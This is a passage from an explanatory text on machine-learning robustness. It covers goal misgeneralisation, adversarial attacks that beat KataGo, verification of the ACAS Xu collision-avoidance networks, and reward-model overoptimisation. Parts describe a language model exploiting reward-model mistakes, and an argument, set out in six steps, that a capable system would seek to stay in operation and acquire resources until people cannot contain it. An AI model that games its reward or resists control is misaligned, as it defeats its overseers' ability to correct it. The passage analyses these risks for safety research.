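They count a system as capable of a task if a suitable prompt or a little further training would make it perform the task well, though they call this part of the definition provisional. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire it.

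In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a second player visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this player with one that used a wrong order. The agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of capability, and it lowered the score less. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong player had a negative score.

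Language models can fail in the same way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it had to evaluate an expression with two unknown variables by first asking for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which was also consistent with all ten examples.

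Inner misalignment usually means a difference between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective its developers trained it on. Outer misalignment is another name for misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once. Early discussions of inner misalignment focused on mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself runs an optimisation process, possibly with its own objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

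Maier and colleagues use "inner misalignment" much more broadly, for any difference between the trained model and the Bayes optimum. By that definition, a CoinRun agent that occasionally falls into lava is misaligned in the same sense as one that runs past the coin. The narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes an agent that plays clumsily from one that skilfully pursues a different goal.

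### From average error to worst-case error

A simple bound relates the average loss in training to the average loss after a distribution shift. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in training, q(x) its probability in use, and L(x) the agent's loss in that situation, which must not be negative. Suppose the shift makes no situation more than c times as frequent, so that q(x) ≤ c × p(x) for every x. Then

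average loss in use = Σ q(x) L(x) ≤ c × Σ p(x) L(x) = c × average loss in training.

Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 10,000 training situations. If c is 2, it fails in at most 2 of 10,000 situations in use. If c is 10,000, it can fail every time, because the situation in which it fails may be the only one it meets in use.

Testing on held-out examples from the training distribution offers little protection. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures, and the developer would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If 10,000 cases produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, which is too high to guarantee anything for c = 10,000.

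In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Every other position had a probability of zero, so no finite c exists, and a perfect training score guarantees nothing about levels where the coin is elsewhere. When 2 per cent of the training levels have randomly placed coins, c is at most 50 for a test made up only of such levels. An agent that falls short of the best possible training reward by 0.1 per cent then falls short by at most 5 per cent in the test.

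Worst-case error is the loss in the worst situation, however rare. To rule out a failure, a developer would have to cover every possible input. Formal methods can do this for some small networks, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to check one by one.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose returns (total rewards, with later ones discounted) lie between 0 and 1. If a share α of training levels is distinguishing, some policy that pursues the substitute goal perfectly has an average training return on the true goal within α of the best possible. If a share β of levels in deployment is distinguishing and the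 agent can lose more than C in return on each, the same policy can lose more than βC on average.

For example, if 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the true goal may lose only 0.01 in training, so an algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may return it. If every level the agent meets after training is distinguishing and C is 0.9, it can lose more than 0.9. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the algorithm.

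Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. In one, cheese usually lay in the top left corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, agents collected keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. With ordinary training, the agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough. The share needed therefore varies between environments, and the 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is not always enough.

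Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best policy's return on a level and the agent's own. During training, an adversary (a second algorithm) looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on such levels more often.

The aim is to minimise the highest regret on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return for any distribution of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle have zero regret on every level. An agent within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level. Its average regret is then at most ε however the levels are weighted, and the size of c no longer matters.

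In the corner maze, when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, every version of this method led to the right goal, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version also edited levels to create similar ones and calculated the regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

The results depended heavily on the regret estimates. When the same editing method estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest mazes. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance and the method underestimates its regret. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when its edits could create them. The method also needs a reward that is correct in those rare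 levels.

*CoinRun* reports that an agent called ACE generalised correctly. After ordinary training, ACE continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards there. Because it had seen this kind of level before it was evaluated, its task was easier than that of the agents that Langosco and colleagues tested.

### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

Go should be a favourable case for avoiding blind spots. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learns by playing against itself and can generate as many games as its developers' computing power allows. Its network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. In an idealised form, self-play training converges to a strategy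 that no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so it first played against early versions of the network and later against stronger ones with more search.

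The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. With a rule added to stop it from passing too early, KataGo beat this adversary in all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It exploits a weakness in how KataGo judges large ring-shaped groups of stones, by getting KataGo to build such a group and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against the strongest network of the time, without the passing rule.

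| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary has learned little beyond how to exploit KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs.

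People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost always beat any opponent. Others have since beaten several more Go programs in this way, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so the weakness is not specific to KataGo.

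In ordinary play, even the best human needs a head start against KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a match in July 2026 in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program by two games to one with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the two stones. The versions of KataGo differ, so we cannot subtract one handicap from the other. But the contrast between receiving two stones and giving nine illustrates how poorly average strength predicts worst-case performance.

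An opponent can make c in the bound very large by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges. If KataGo made such a losing blunder in 1 of 10,000 games against itself, an adversary that caused it in 97.3 per cent of games would make it 9,730 times as frequent.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half the computing power of its original training. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move.

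Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later KataGo networks that had trained on more positions from known attacks. They also alternated between training a network and training an adversary against it, for nine rounds. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer network instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. They trained new attacks against each defended network.

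| Defended network | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of defence | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4 |
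| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the network lost only a few per cent of its games to attacks it had already faced, and the separately trained attack almost never won once the network used 4,096 visits.

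However, that attack used less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended network. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the network to resist them, which limited how many attacks the network could learn from. Human experts could carry out several of the new attacks. None of the defended networks was as robust as a human player, who can easily learn to avoid the trap.

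The nine rounds resemble the search for high-regret levels, which worked well in mazes. In a small maze, a program can calculate the best possible return exactly, and an edit can quickly produce another level of the same kind. In Go, the best result from a position is generally unknown, and each new attack takes a long training run. Success in mazes is therefore weak evidence that the method would remove the blind spots of a much larger system.

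KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. The vision transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom explore positions it misjudges. They did not train a comparable program without self-play to test this directly.

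KataGo has since adopted transformers. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger analysis and fewer errors in complicated fights. These gains are in positions that players usually analyse, and the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that using a transformer is enough to resist ring attacks.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides some further evidence about self-play. It studied agents in simple versions of poker and other games while an adversary removed some of their available actions. Removing deliberately chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. However, this adversary could change what its victims were allowed to do, while the opponents in the Go experiments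 had to win by legal moves.

Approximation error does not explain why KataGo lost to the original ring attack, since further training on suitable positions largely removed that failure. No one knows whether a network of this size could resist every attack. An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the network's worst-case loss rate, because a better adversary may exist.

### Wrong about a position or pursuing another goal

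An agent can misjudge rare positions without having a different goal, and this is the most natural description of KataGo's losses. Its estimated chance of winning stays high until shortly before the capture, and deeper search improves its estimates and its results, as one would expect if it had misjudged the position. Shah and colleagues' definition would also require the losing moves to fit some other goal that KataGo pursues competently, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues identify one.

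Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels. These results are consistent with an error in how the network evaluates a particular shape, but they do not explain how the error arose.

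A post on an online forum, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, prompted a debate about whether KataGo has nearly the right concept of a safe group, with one or two bugs that further training could fix, or makes a vast number of separate misjudgements. The results of Tseng and colleagues fit the second possibility better. Most of their successful attacks exploited rings, though the gift attack did not. A network that had learned to handle some rings still failed on others that looked almost the same to a human.

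CoinRun is harder to classify. The agent may have the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may still seek reward and wrongly believe that the reward is there. Both would produce the same moves, so it is impossible to tell which is correct from the agent's behaviour alone.

Langosco and colleagues therefore examined the two parts of the agent separately. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor during training. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, so it was not simply heading for the place with the highest estimate. "It moves right" describes the agent's behaviour better than any single belief about the coin, and the definition of Shah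 and colleagues requires only a description of behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues also describe a formal test of whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal. The test compares how well two explanations predict the agent's path: that it is heading for some location, and that it reacts in fixed ways to what is in front of it. In a small grid, an agent that went to the right place and one that went to the wrong place each had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, while one that mostly wandered at random had about a 7 per cent probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger, so they could not apply the test to CoinRun.

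The distinction affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A better model of the world would make the agent more competent, including at reaching the wrong outcome if its estimate of reward is biased. More search reduced KataGo's losses from 97 to 72 per cent of games, but a CoinRun agent that became better at jumping over obstacles would only run past the coin more reliably.

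## A collision-avoidance table compressed into neural networks

Go has too many positions for anyone to rule out every blunder, but an encounter between two aircraft is much simpler. Seven numbers describe it well enough to choose a manoeuvre, so researchers have been able to prove how some small neural networks for collision avoidance behave across whole ranges of inputs, which testing cannot do.

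The networks came from research on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Once a second, ACAS Xu gives the aircraft one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary.

### From a table to 45 networks

The designers computed the advice in advance with dynamic programming, which belongs to the same family of methods as policy iteration. Collisions and unnecessary alerts both carry penalties. The method scores each advisory in each situation by adding its immediate penalty to the penalty expected from acting as well as possible from then on. The system issues the advisory with the best score in the resulting table.

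The situation consists of the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million situations with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. This was still too much for certified aircraft computers, which are often old because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The target was less than 120 megabytes.

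Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the reduced table. An ordinary squared loss gave accurate scores but often the wrong advice. If the table scores the two best advisories at 10.0 and 9.9 and the network swaps these scores, each error is only 0.1, but the advice changes. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

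| Representation | Size | Typical error in the scores | Situations with different advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced table | over 2 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 3.0 | over 6% |
| Single network | 2.4 MB | 0.92 | 2.02% |

For comparison, the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 18. The 2.02 per cent is 2.4 million situations, with common and rare ones weighted equally.

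The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together these are about as large as the single network, but only one has to run at a time, so they were slightly faster than the table. The published 2.02 per cent does not apply to these small networks, which the researchers compared with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

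| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert (%) | Encounters with a reversed turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67.1 | 2.7 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 56.7 | 4.8 |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.56 | 61.0 | 4.4 |
| After also training for later adjustments | 1.45 | 65.1 | 3.1 |

The jump came from a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks fit jumps poorly, so Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training scores and added it back afterwards with a formula.

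The second change corrected a side effect of the new loss, which had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores. ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores before it chooses an advisory, for instance to stop strong turns from ending too early. With the wider gap, these adjustments no longer changed the choice of advisory as intended. Julian and colleagues therefore defined the best advisory in the loss as the one with the best score after the adjustments.

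The paper reports that the final networks outperform the table on everything except reversals, but the evidence that they reduce near collisions is weak. If every encounter counts equally, the table had about 1,472 near collisions and the networks about 1,451, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In these simulations, the networks were about as safe as the table.

### The errors that remain with the whole table

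If the population consists of the 120 million situations in the table, each counted once, the training set is the entire population. The empirical risk then equals the population risk, so the estimation error is zero. There is also no noise, because the table contains exactly one score for each advisory in each situation. Any shortfall must therefore come from approximation error or optimisation error.

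The optimisation error cannot be negative here, because the network with the lowest empirical risk also has the lowest population risk. In this special case, Maier and colleagues are right to mark all three errors as nonnegative.

Nobody has measured how the shortfall divides between the two remaining errors, approximation and optimisation. A network with 600,000 parameters probably cannot reproduce 600 million scores exactly, so some approximation error is likely. Using more than six hidden layers brought little improvement, but the extra layers may not have helped to represent the table, or training may have failed to use them.

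Real aircraft are rarely in exactly the situations the table lists. For situations in between, the table uses the nearest one it contains, so its advice can change abruptly, while a network's scores change continuously. If we include these situations in the population, estimation error can return, and the table's answer is no longer obviously the right one. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near collision. A network can therefore fall short of its training objective and still give better advice in some encounters.

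### How Reluplex proves a property

Simulations check individual encounters, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover all inputs in a range at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a verification method for networks of ReLU neurons and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The method checks properties, which are statements that every input in a given range produces an output meeting a given condition. One such property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

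Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the developer has a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a matter of solving linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method does efficiently. Once we know whether each ReLU passes on its input or outputs zero, the whole problem is linear. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

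1. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows them to disagree.
2. It uses the simplex method to adjust the variables until all the linear conditions hold.
3. If a ReLU's output does not match its input, it corrects one of the two and then repairs any linear conditions that this breaks.
4. If it has had to correct the same ReLU five times, it considers the positive and negative cases separately.
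5. Throughout the search, it uses the known limits on some variables to narrow the limits on others. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, for example, the negative case needs no further attention.

One simple example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1. To find out whether the output can reach 0.5, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The first ReLU must then output 0.5, so its input must be 0.5, which makes x = 0.5. The second ReLU receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. All conditions now hold, so the output can reach 0.5, and Reluplex did not have to consider any separate cases to show this.

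The limits on the ReLU inputs are enough to prove that this network's output can never reach 1.5. The first ReLU's input is at most 1 and the second's is at most 0, so the output is at most 1.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to consider separate cases for only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so some properties may take far too long to check even on a small network.

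### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in the same situation | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 |
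| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching | 42 | held for all |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft | 42 | held for all |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | held |
| "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away (two properties) | 1 each | both held |
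| Strong left turn if an intruder is nearby, even after a weak right turn | 1 | held |
| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out |
| "Clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | failed |

The 35 failures were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers accepted this behaviour, which means the property was too strict. The last failure listed was a real error. In the counterexample, the network contradicted the collision-avoidance table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

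The proofs cover less than the short descriptions suggest. The property for an approaching intruder directly ahead applies only to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and to high speeds. One of the properties for distant intruders covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, but only headings within 0.3 degrees of opposite to the aircraft's own, so it does not rule out an error at 1 degree from opposite.

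Reluplex is also exact only in theory, because Katz and colleagues implemented it for speed with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They monitored the accumulated rounding error, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

Researchers still use the 45 networks as a benchmark, for instance in *MUC-G4* (2025), which is about verifying compressed networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks. Size remains a serious obstacle to verification. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the language model Chinchilla has about five million times as many.

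### Correct advice and safe flights

All ten properties concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop, in which each advisory changes the situation on which the next is based.

They made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis works backwards:

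1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so that the network gives only one advisory in each grid cell.
2. Divide all unsafe situations into groups, and calculate which situations one second earlier could have led to each group.
3. Keep only those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the unsafe situation, and go back another second.
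4. Stop when no earlier situations remain, which proves that the group is unreachable, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. At that distance the system is not yet active, so the path is a complete route from a normal flight to a near collision.
5. Replay any such path with the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

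With about 1.27 million groups, the method usually took less than a minute to find near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. A third involved a sudden change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

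They did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs. With the original networks, they found a near collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

These results concern an early research prototype and do not show that any ACAS Xu system in service is unsafe. According to Katz and colleagues, development of ACAS Xu itself had focused on the lookup table up to 2017. Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the table, so we cannot tell how many of the near collisions come from approximation or optimisation error. A network that reproduced the table perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes. The slow aircraft that turned too late may be an example of such a mistake, since Bak and Tran suggest the system needs a longer range.

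### How much testing can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For large n, it is

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 1.5 million simulated encounters produce no collisions, the true rate could therefore still be 2 in a million.

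*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by researchers and by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, describes the standard for the most critical functions of large passenger aircraft. Such a function may fail at most once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may disable it. By the formula, a test to demonstrate that rate would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, any change to the network would restart the count.

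Simulation is much faster than flight, but it measures the failure rate only for the encounters it generates. Bak and Tran compared their backward search with random simulations under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft were also approaching the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near collisions, so a developer who ran one batch would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing none. In 150 million simulations, there were no near collisions in which the aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. As with the adversaries in Go, a search aimed at failures found cases that ordinary trials almost never reach.

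Engineers also have to convert errors per decision into failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles. It would have 0.06 failures per hour in a city with one obstacle per minute, and 0.001 in the countryside with one obstacle per hour.

Theoretical bounds on the population risk are too loose to guarantee an error rate of one in a billion in practice. For a network with a VC dimension of 100,000, Delseny and colleagues calculate that the uniform-convergence bound needs about 10¹⁵ training examples to guarantee that training and operational error differ by at most 10⁻⁵, which is still 10,000 times that rate.

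### Monitors with a fallback

A developer can also accept that the network will sometimes fail and add a monitor that checks its inputs and outputs while it runs. If something looks wrong, the monitor hands control to a simpler fallback that performs less well but that engineers can trust. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data or for unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. They warn that neither kind is guaranteed to be reliable.

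Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. To bring the failure rate down to once in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback must catch all but 1 in 100,000 of these errors. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 300,000 errors without a miss, and collecting that many would take three billion hours. A monitor therefore does not reduce the amount of ordinary testing, but it helps if engineers can provoke the network's errors deliberately, or if the monitor and fallback are simple enough to verify.

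Designers can also use verification to decide when the monitor should intervene. In principle, the monitor could use a network with rounded inputs at speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, where Bak and Tran proved it safe, and another method at lower speeds. But the proof applies only if the intruder flies straight, which the monitor could not determine in advance.

Another option is to run several networks and take a majority vote, but this helps only if they fail in different situations. Networks trained on the same table could easily share the table's mistakes. Delseny and colleagues suggest varying the training data, the type of model, the sensors and the hardware, though they consider it difficult to show that the resulting systems fail independently.

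### The three errors as engineering tasks

Delseny and colleagues link approximation error to the engineers' choice of model class, estimation error to their choice of training data, and optimisation error to their choice of training algorithm. To certify a system, engineers would have to justify each choice, for instance by showing that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. For the ACAS Xu networks, the table is complete, so engineers have to justify the data by showing instead that the table gives safe advice.

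The white paper compares the model's overall uncertainty with the acceptable risk for the whole system, rather than setting a separate limit for each error. If the uncertainty is much higher than the acceptable risk, the system needs independent protection, such as a monitor, as well as careful development. If the two are similar, engineers have to count the model's errors together with ordinary design faults. If the uncertainty is much lower, existing standards are sufficient.

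This makes sense for safety, since a collision harms a passenger just as much whether it results from optimisation error or approximation error. Distinguishing the types of error is useful afterwards, when engineers have to decide what to change. The white paper describes itself as work in progress, covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and is not a regulation.

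### Systems without a checkable specification

Researchers could verify the ACAS Xu networks because they could write down what the networks should do as conditions on a few numbers, such as "within 500 feet" and "strong right turn". Delseny and colleagues contrast this with a system that has to detect pedestrians in camera images. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but no one can express "person" as inequalities between pixels. The training examples therefore become part of the specification, and any gap in them is also a gap in the definition of correct behaviour.

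Some weaker properties need no such definition. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to an input could change a network's advice. At one of the five points they tested, changes of up to 0.025 in each input value never changed the advice, but changes of up to 0.05 could. The same property can be defined for images, but a network that has it may give the same wrong answer for an image and all its slight variations. The size of a numerical change is also a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person.

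Bak and Tran's rounding method depends on the network having few inputs. Five inputs with 100 grid steps each give 10 billion combinations. For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs.

Testing and monitoring are possible without a formal specification, but both need a way to recognise a failure. If a network multiplies two numbers, a short program can check every answer even if nobody can verify the network itself. A person or another trained model has to judge an essay or medical advice, and the judge's own mistakes limit how low a failure rate the test can establish.

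## The argument for a limit on optimisation

If no program can check an answer, developers often use a judge's scores for training as well as testing, and the judge's mistakes become part of the objective. Maier and colleagues combine this problem with the failure of training to meet its objective exactly, and conclude that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

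1. Training is inexact, so a system does not fully meet its stated objective.
2. The objective is also misspecified. Human preferences are vague, people disagree about them, and even one person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no formula captures them completely.
3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make the real goal stop improving or get worse, as in Goodhart's law. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
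4. A sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will also pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help it achieve the first one.
5. Beyond some level of capability, which is also unknown in advance, people could no longer contain a system that does this with the wrong goal.
6. Developers should therefore stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

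The first step holds in practice for most large systems. The second is convincing for an objective such as being helpful, but not for winning at Go. Neither step establishes how much harm the gaps do, so the argument depends heavily on the third step.

### Mistakes in a learned reward

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a language model's responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to earn high predicted ratings.

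The same mistake counts as a different kind of error at each stage of training. The reward model is trained to predict human judgements from a limited number of examples, so some of its mistakes are estimation error. The language model's objective is the reward model's score, mistakes included, so at this stage the mistakes are misspecification relative to what people want. A language model that met this objective perfectly would exploit every mistake that raises the score. Training the language model further will not correct the mistakes, but training the reward model on more human judgements might, especially judgements of responses the language model has learned to produce.

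Optimisation also makes rare mistakes common. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to 1 in 10,000 responses. If the developer generates 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping such a mistake is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 responses, it is 63 per cent. Choosing the best of n responses can make any given response up to n times as frequent, so n corresponds to c in the bound for agents under distribution shift.

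Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), finding that optimising the scores of small reward models eventually made the language model worse on the true objective. To prevent this, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

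Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, that is, if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the old model's rewards start at 1 and exceed any larger value t with probability 1/t³, so the average is 1.5. If the new model produces rewards above 1,000 once in 1,000 responses instead of once in a billion, the average doubles to 3, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing rewards above a million once in a million responses would raise the average as much, at a divergence of 0.00003. Nearly all responses are the same as before, so if the extreme rewards are mistakes, the new model is no more useful than the old one.

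With normally distributed rewards of variance 1, the same two divergences would allow the average to rise by at most 0.16 and 0.007.

### Selecting on a proxy

The third step rests on a theory by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. They write

proxy = goal + discrepancy,

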